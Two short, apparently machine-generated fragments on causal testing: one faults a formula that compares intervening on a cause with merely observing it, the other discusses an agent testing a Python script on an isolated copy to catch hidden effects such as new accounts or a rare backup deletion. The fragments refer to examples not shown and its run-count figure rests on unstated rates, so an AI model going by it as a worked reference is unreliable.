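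The formula printed for this check is wrong, though the procedure in the example is sound. The formula rejects an arrow if setting the cause and merely observing it give the same probabilities for the effect. That would reject the arrow from the sprinkler to the lawn, because the lawn is healthy with probability 0.9 in both cases. The check should compare what happens when the cause takes different values.

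The agent with the Python script could do something similar by running the script on an isolated copy of the system and checking for new accounts. This would reveal an effect that occurs every time, as long as the agent knows to look for it. Testing the clean-up script on a copy would protect the real backup, but the agent would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one deletion.
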